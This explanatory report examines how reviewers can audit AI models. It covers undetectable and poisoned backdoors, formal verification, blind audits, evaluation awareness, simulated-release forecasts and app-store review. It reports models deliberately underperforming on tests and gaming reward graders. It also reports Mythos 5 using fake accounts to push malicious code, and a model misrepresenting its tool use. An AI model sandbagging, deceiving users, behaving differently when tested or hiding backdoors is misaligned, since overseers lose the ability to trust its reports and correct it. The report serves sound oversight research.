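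In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company never saw, and the model does well. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells a "profile-cleaning" service in which it tells customers how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves the loan.

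Formally, the dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly to get the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

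If the bank can only query the model, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check that overrides the model's usual answer when an input carries a valid signature. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to produce such an input, so its queries won't trigger the backdoor. Seeing other people's doctored applications wouldn't help it make new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

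A bank that could read the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise it. Hiding a backdoor from such an inspector is harder, and they managed it only for simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm and data but draws these numbers from a source with a secret pattern. They look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the pattern. Once someone has used the backdoor, however, an observer who compares one doctored input with the original can work out the key.

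The proof for inspectors with full access needs stronger assumptions. For one type of network, finding the backdoor means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and a short vector connects two nearby points. For a second type, random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables. Goldwasser and colleagues connect this to the planted clique problem, which is to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network.

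### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory. Their names are similar to CLWE, so the algorithm might seem to undermine the CLWE assumption.

Those two problems concern structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. The new algorithm exploits that regularity. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage over generic lattices also appears only when the structure is far larger than anything in current encryption standards. CLWE rests on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*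 (2026), a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work report that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

The backdoor proof for inspectors with full access therefore still holds, and there is, if anything, slightly more reason to trust it now. The signature-based backdoor needs only some one-way function, so a trainer who had built it on structured lattices could switch to a different signature scheme if attacks on those lattices became practical. Such attacks are far from practical. CIRG estimated that they would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the current US standards.

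### Replies to the backdoor result

The full-access result may not apply to frontier models because it concerns a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. A frontier model's developer adjusts the weights in many layers through a long training run, which might well destroy a pattern hidden in the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

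They also show, however, that further training won't necessarily remove a backdoor. Any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but standard training methods don't change it at all. Someone who tried to train it would presumably notice that it wasn't changing, so this trick is more useful against a buyer who runs a quick clean-up than against a careful inspector.

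Outsiders can plant backdoors too, by slipping examples with false labels into the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through labels cannot be both easy for the attacker to install and infeasible for everyone else to reconstruct. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the secret rule that triggers the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and with a cryptographically hard rule both stayed at chance.

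This result is more useful to a developer worried about its data than to a reviewer worried about the developer. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, but a reviewer of a new model usually has none. It also excludes attackers who can choose the weights or the random numbers used in training, which a developer can do with its own model. Kaneko notes that other researchers have hidden secrets by writing them directly into a model's weights.

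A reviewer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024) describes methods that need only queries to the model. The simplest version works when the right answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for x + r equals the answer for x plus the answer for r. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x is very unlikely to appear in either. This approach can remove every backdoor from a model if the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one with a strong regular wave pattern. There is no reason to expect that of the answers to requests for legal advice or computer code.

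Another defence adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this neutralises backdoors that depend on small changes to the input. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Adding more noise to counter this eventually makes the model useless for honest customers.

Reviewers can also check the training itself. Cryptographic methods allow a trainer to prove that it ran a particular algorithm on particular data, but in the random-weights example the dishonest trainer did that and tampered only with the random numbers. The reviewers would therefore need to supply the random numbers themselves, or get them from a group of servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training, which probably rules it out for frontier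 models at present.

Such proofs work best when the customer specifies the training procedure and only rents the computers. A frontier developer designs its own procedure and chooses its own data, so a reviewer would have to judge both whether those choices were sound and whether the developer followed them. Ordinary training logs are much easier to check, but a dishonest developer can falsify them. Most hidden faults are probably much cruder than these constructions, and experiments are needed to measure how often auditors find them.

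### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves how a system behaves across a whole range of inputs, instead of testing a sample of them. For example, an artificial neuron might double one input, subtract another, and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. If the first input is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.9. This proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges, including any an attacker might choose.

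A verification tool carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range stays within the permitted limits, the tool has proved the property. The range is often too wide because the method ignores some of the connections between neurons, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases.

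Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. In each task, the organisers supply a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit, and the tool must prove that the output condition always holds or find an input that breaks it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, since a false proof of safety is worse than none. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks such as these:

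| What the network does | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable within a given region |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | For given ranges of sensor readings, the prediction stays in the expected range |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings don't break limits, such as those on voltage, by more than a tolerance |
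| Labels small images, using a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Labels photographs, using VGG16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change, from a single pixel to all of them |

The tools often run out of time on these tasks. ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers have long used as a test, has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The transformers in the competition use the same basic design as today's language models, but the team that proposed them limited them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. These transformers label only about 60% of images correctly. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters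 and accept whole books. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The backdoor result also limits what faster verification tools could achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer could take a method that produces perfectly robust models, whose answers never change when an input changes slightly, and use it to make a fragile, backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. An efficient tool that certified every robust model and no fragile one would distinguish them, so the proof rules out such a tool. A verifier that never certifies a fragile model must therefore sometimes fail to certify a robust one or take impractically long.

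Even a successful proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas real computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that an input very close to the boundary between passing and failing can pass or fail depending on how the software does its arithmetic. This could matter a great deal for an aircraft, though it matters little for a chatbot's tone.

Knowing what to prove is harder. The properties in the table are statements about numbers, such as a voltage or the score for a label. "The model never helps anyone build a biological weapon" can't be stated that way, because whether an answer helps depends on what it means, who is asking and what they already know. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may be useful to a nurse and to a terrorist. Even apparently precise properties can fail to ensure safety. A network that mistakes a stop sign for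 a speed limit sign can be provably robust if it makes the same mistake after every small change to the image.

One way to express meaning in numbers is to have a second network score the first one's output. One task in the competition uses a network that generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. The proof shows that the two networks agree, but the picture could still be wrong if both make the same mistake. A proof that a chatbot never produces text that a harm detector would flag would have the same weakness, because a jailbreak could still elicit harmful text that the detector misses.

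Precise claims are easier to make about the software around a model than about the model itself. "This agent cannot open a network connection" is a claim about operating system permissions, and engineers can sometimes prove such claims whatever the model's weights contain. But an agent that needs the internet for its job must be allowed to connect, and a proof about its permissions would not cover what it sends.

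## Experiments on hidden faults and on models that recognise tests

A proof that some backdoors are undetectable does not establish how well auditors can find more ordinary faults. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### Audits of models with planted faults

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a model they had trained to seek high scores from the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, including by exploiting those systems' supposed mistakes. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate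 to recipes that didn't need any.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could study its weights and search its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not find it. Because only one team was limited to queries, its failure might partly reflect who was on it. The task was also easier than usual because the training data included documents describing the scoring mistakes, and faults that arise by accident are seldom explained in this way.

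Every team in the exercise examined a model that had a fault, so the exercise could not show how often auditors would wrongly judge a harmless one to be faulty. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, mixed harmless models in with the faulty ones. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the referee could use to confirm that the ability was still there. The other three had no hidden abilities, but they had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

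A second team of three or four people then had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They had a practice round with simpler models, followed by a harder final game in two phases.

| Audit | What the auditors could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | Study the weights and search the training data | 3 days | All three found the objective |
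| Hidden objective, fourth team | Query the model | 3 days | Did not find it |
| Sandbagging, practice round | Read transcripts and vary the prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Sandbagging, final game, phase one | The same, and examine the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, final game, phase two | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

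In the first phase of the final game, four auditors had about a working week. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones, which is worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model. The auditors had access to the models' internal activity, and a probe (a simple classifier trained to read that activity) correctly flagged deception in one sandbagging model. But it also raised false alarms about harmless models, and the auditors had no good way to tell which readings to believe.

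Training the models helped more. In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked answers to the test questions. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, including the one the auditors had missed. But the same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

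A reviewer who only wants to learn how capable a model is may not need that proof, because they can train every model on a correct example and then measure it, whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. The training brought back the hidden ability only when the example came from the test in question. For a test of biological weapons skills, someone would therefore have to supply a correct answer, which may not exist and which nobody should want to circulate. The reviewer also needs the developer's permission to fine-tune the model.

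This sample is too small to estimate how often auditors succeed in general. If the five models were independent trials, 2 correct out of 5 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. In addition, all the sandbagging models in the final game came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and only one team audited them.

It is harder to say how planted faults compare with natural ones. The sandbagging models had been trained directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might train them. A model that sandbagged because of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal what it was doing. But it might also resist the training that worked so well here, and a password is an unusually clear-cut trigger. Experimenters plant faults so that they know what a test should find. Reviewers of a real model don't know this, so if they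 find nothing, they have no answer key to check whether they missed a fault.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model with a fault can pass an audit if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions.

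Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. All of these models are now behind the frontier, so current ones would probably score higher.

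The scores are sensitive to which AI appears in the conversation and to how the question is worded. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those with other AI models, and the identity of the AI accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts. A set of questions that works well for one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08, while the best and worst models differed by only 0.13. Li and colleagues correct for both problems and regard their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That bound depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

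Smaller open-weight models are worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found two much larger Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could recognise evaluations.

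Many of the 37 models seem to have been recognising tests by their exam formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which real requests could look like exam questions and test questions could look casual, the best score fell to 0.622 and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance. Reviewers can therefore make tests somewhat harder to recognise by avoiding exam formatting. This probably won't be enough for frontier models, which can use cues other than layout.

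### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way. Nayan and colleagues checked for a change in behaviour by giving one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. It clearly complied at nearly the same rate in both, 11.2% and 11.4%, so most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers.

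They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with various framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it stressed that the situation was real. Some effects on individual models were larger. Qwen2-7B, for example, complied about 30 percentage points more often when told to treat the request as hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks overstate how safely models will behave in use. Their averages don't quite support this, because stressing that a situation was real made the models at least as careful as mentioning a grader did. But a sentence of framing can cut average compliance by about a third, which makes it hard to set a pass mark.

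A small experiment on frontier models, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a much bigger change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls the result very tentative.

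In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. The correct purpose and a wrong one shifted the results in opposite directions. The line in the Fable 5.2 experiment also revealed the test's purpose, so the two findings are reasonably consistent.

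All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in a customer's system. Evaluation awareness can therefore lead a gatekeeper to reject a safe model as well as to clear an unsafe one, so the gatekeeper can't correct for it just by assuming that every model is a bit worse than it looks.

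A model may also behave badly because it concludes that its environment is not real. During the UK AISI cyber tests that reached real people in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

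Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since that reasoning was wrong when it mattered. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or better recognition of tests.

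### An evaluator that declined to give a verdict

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, ran preliminary tests and then declined to assess the model's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which draws on the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests), the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, complains that Anthropic treated this as a minor detail when it should have been a serious warning. Apollo was right not to draw a conclusion from an uninformative test, but no rule made the release depend on its verdict, so the release went ahead without delay.

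By Anthropic's own measure, Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic warned against being reassured by this, in a passage of the model's card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, because other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5 again described significant evaluation awareness that the model did not always mention.

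Heidari and colleagues found the same problem in six open-weight models. Probes trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations in all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no remark suggesting that the prompt might be a test. Prompts with the most test-like internal readings were hardly more likely than others to produce such a remark. The probes may have partly detected style, since benchmark questions read differently from chat messages. Even so, a reviewer who counts only these remarks could easily underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

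On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help overseers keep track of AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, considered whether it was being evaluated. The model did not necessarily believe that it was, or act on the thought. But a reviewer who wanted to know how it behaves when the thought never occurs to it would have had only the other 4% of runs to study, and those may not be typical.

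Anthropic tried to measure how often such thoughts affect the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge then scored how strongly the awareness was connected to the model's choices. The judge connected it to a definite choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made those choices. The objection is fair, because nobody can adjust the test results for the effect without knowing its size and direction.

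Researchers can estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal them as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They separately measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use and how inclined they were to do so unprompted.

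### Using real conversations as the test

A developer can start from real conversations instead of making an artificial test more lifelike. OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply.

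An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged every reply against a fixed description. If, for example, 40 out of 100,000 replies misled the user about what tools the model had used, the forecast for real use was 40 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers applied the same descriptions to real conversations with the new model and compared the resulting rates with the forecasts.

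The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some for forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others for the model's actions, such as deceiving the user. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively, when the results were already known.

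They compared the method with OpenAI's existing safety tests, which cover only the forbidden-content categories and reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. The existing tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Prompts that made an old model misbehave are apparently a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see more or less misbehaviour from a new one.

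A gatekeeper would also want to know the rate itself, and here the results were mixed. The researchers had preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they wrote them down in advance so that they couldn't choose the flattering ones later. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The data gave it no support (p = 0.66). The second, that it would forecast them better than the existing tests, passed narrowly (p = 0.047). The counts for GPT-5.4 help to explain why:

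| Change in the real rate | Categories where simulation beat "no change" | Categories where simulation beat the existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| By less than that | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did well where rates changed a lot and that GPT-5.4 resembled its predecessor in many categories. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a reviewer cannot rely on the forecasts only in those cases. The 92% figure has the same limitation. The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones across three releases (r = 0.91), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare.

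The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers already knew about this behaviour and were looking for it, but the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. When the researchers removed those differences by comparing simulations with each other, the largest error in any category was about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main cause, so a later study may well do better.

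Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit was run on a simulation of that release only afterwards, but it would have revealed the behaviour in advance. This is a single success, however, and the behaviour was fairly common. The third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and the audit after release found none.

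### What a simulated release leaves out

The simulation seems to deal with most of the evaluation awareness problem, at least for chat. When asked to identify transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Suppose a model could tell tests from real jobs just as well while it worked, and cheated on 20% of the jobs it took to be real and on none that it took to be tests. Testers would see it cheat on about 0.2% of jobs, and customers would see it cheat on about 19%.

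On all three of the study's measures, the rate of evaluation awareness in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. However, Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model would have to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original AI model persisted even after another model rewrote the last several messages. These studies don't show whether a frontier model could use those traces to spot a simulation.

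Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and other people's work, and running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead had another AI model invent plausible results for the tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

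Simulations would mostly miss rare disasters. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also lack the new uses that people find for a new model, and may lack determined attackers. The ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, companies that connect to the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files, which presumably include some of the more consequential uses. The researchers want other tests for these risks alongside the simulation.

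For a gatekeeper, the biggest difficulty is that the developer controls every part of the test. OpenAI supplied the conversations, the new model, the model that graded it and the measurements after release, and it published only totals and statistical comparisons. There is no sign that OpenAI was dishonest, and it counts in its favour that it published a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 and a hypothesis that failed. But a dishonest developer could run the simulation on a different version of the model, or use a grader that overlooks bad replies. If it used the same lenient grader after release, the forecast would match the measured outcome even though both were wrong.

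Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise on three models, using 100,000 conversations for each from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. For the misalignment categories, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the grader worked without access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, but the difference was not statistically significant. An independent reviewer could therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts with query access alone, though only for chat, and so far only for models from OpenAI, whose chatbot produced the conversations.

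## The record of software marketplaces

Experiments with planted faults and simulated releases cover a few models at a time, usually with the developer's help. App stores review millions of products a year from strangers, some of them criminals, so the stores' record is better evidence of how well review works when submitters try to evade it.

### How app review works

Developers have to identify themselves and accept Apple's rules before they can submit an iPhone app. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, automated scans then look for known malware, and human reviewers check that the description, marketing text and screenshots are accurate. This makes it harder for criminals to pass malware off as a popular app or to promise features that don't exist. Reviewers also check whether the app asks for sensitive data it doesn't need, as a torch app would if it asked for access to the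 user's contacts.

Apple distributes approved apps with a cryptographic signature, so a phone can detect and refuse an altered copy. The signature doesn't cover what the app later downloads from its developer's server.

Apple reviews an app again each time it is updated. After release, Apple relies partly on user complaints, which can expose an app that behaved perfectly during review. It can remove a dangerous app immediately and notify the people who downloaded it. The phone's operating system also limits the damage a malicious app can do, but Apple notes that these limits can't protect people from choices they are tricked into making. It concedes that the store's security measures alone "can never be perfect".

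### What the stores count

Apple publishes yearly totals. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives these for 2025:

| What Apple counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | Over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | Over 2 million |
| Rejected for privacy violations | Over 443,000 |
| Rejected as copies, spam or otherwise misleading | Over 371,000 |
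| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | Over 22,000 |
| Apps removed for changing their behaviour after approval | Nearly 59,000 |
| Developer accounts closed over fraud concerns | 193,000 |

Apple rejected about 22% of submissions, including nearly 800,000 updates to existing apps. Most of the rejected submissions were probably not attacks, because Apple rejects apps for breaking any of its guidelines, which cover quality as well as security. Hidden features account for only about 1 rejection in 90.

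Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Both figures were down from 2024, when Google rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts, according to TechSpot. Google credits developer verification, compulsory checks before review and testing requirements with discouraging bad actors. That may be right, but the totals would also fall if attackers had become better at hiding.

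The number of rejections can't show how well review works because it leaves out the bad apps that were approved. Suppose two stores each reject 2 million bad apps in a year. The first received 2.02 million bad apps and approved 20,000 of them, a false clearance rate of about 1%. The second received 4 million and approved half. Both could announce that they had stopped 2 million bad apps. To tell them apart, someone would have to take a random sample of approved apps and examine each one much more thoroughly than the reviewers did. Apple's announcement doesn't include such an audit.

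The 59,000 removals are more informative, because all of those apps had passed review. Apple describes puzzle games and calculators that developers modified after approval to commit financial fraud. The removals equal 0.8% of the roughly 7.1 million submissions Apple approved, but this isn't a false clearance rate. Apple may have approved some of the apps in earlier years, an app with ten updates counts ten times among the approvals, and the removals don't include apps that nobody has caught.

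### Evidence from outside the companies

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge traced the sources of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices, using a security company's records from June to September 2019. Between 10% and 24% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app, such as malware or aggressive adware. Google Play supplied 87% of all installs and 67% of the unwanted ones. Other app markets supplied 5.7% of installs but over 10% of the unwanted ones.

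An install from another market was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Some of that difference may come from who uses other markets and what kinds of app they look for, but it is reasonable evidence that Google's review helps. Most unwanted apps still reached people through Google Play, because most apps did. TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps* reports that in 2025 Google's on-device scanner flagged 27 million malicious apps from outside Google Play. Calculating a risk per install from that figure would require knowing how many harmless apps came from the same places.

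Browser extensions have a worse record. In *What Is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass studied extensions that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had known security flaws. Between July 2020 and February 2023, these extensions had almost 350 million users in total, counting a person once for each extension. About 280 million of those users had extensions with malware, which stayed in the store for 380 days on average. The study could count only extensions that someone had eventually identified, so, like Google's own totals, it leaves out anything that no one detected.

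The value of app review was also disputed in Epic v. Apple, an antitrust case tried in 2021. Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, wanted to distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store. Courthouse News Service reported that Apple's head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, called the process the best way to guarantee a safe store, and that Epic's lawyers attacked it. The *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, largely accepted Apple's argument on this point. In a passage that MacStories quotes, the judge found little dispute that completely unrestricted installation from other sources would increase malware infections. She concluded that central distribution improves security in a "narrow" sense, mainly by preventing social engineering, or attacks that trick the user.

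That finding fits Apple's account that its human reviewers mostly look for misrepresentation. But the finding compares Apple's store with having no gatekeeper, so it does little to show how many bad apps Apple approves or whether a lighter review would work nearly as well.

### Agent-skill hubs and the ClawHavoc campaign

Skill hubs are the closest thing to an app store for AI agents. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. When a user's request is relevant to the skill, the agent reads the instructions and follows them, often with the user's own access to files and the internet.

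Anthropic introduced the agent skill format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024. A plugin ran on its maker's servers, could perform only the operations it had declared, and had to pass automated and human review. A skill can contain instructions for anything the agent can do, and the major community hubs don't require a security review before publication. Some hubs run automated scanners and show users the results, but others, including SkillsMP, which lists over four million skill files, don't run any.

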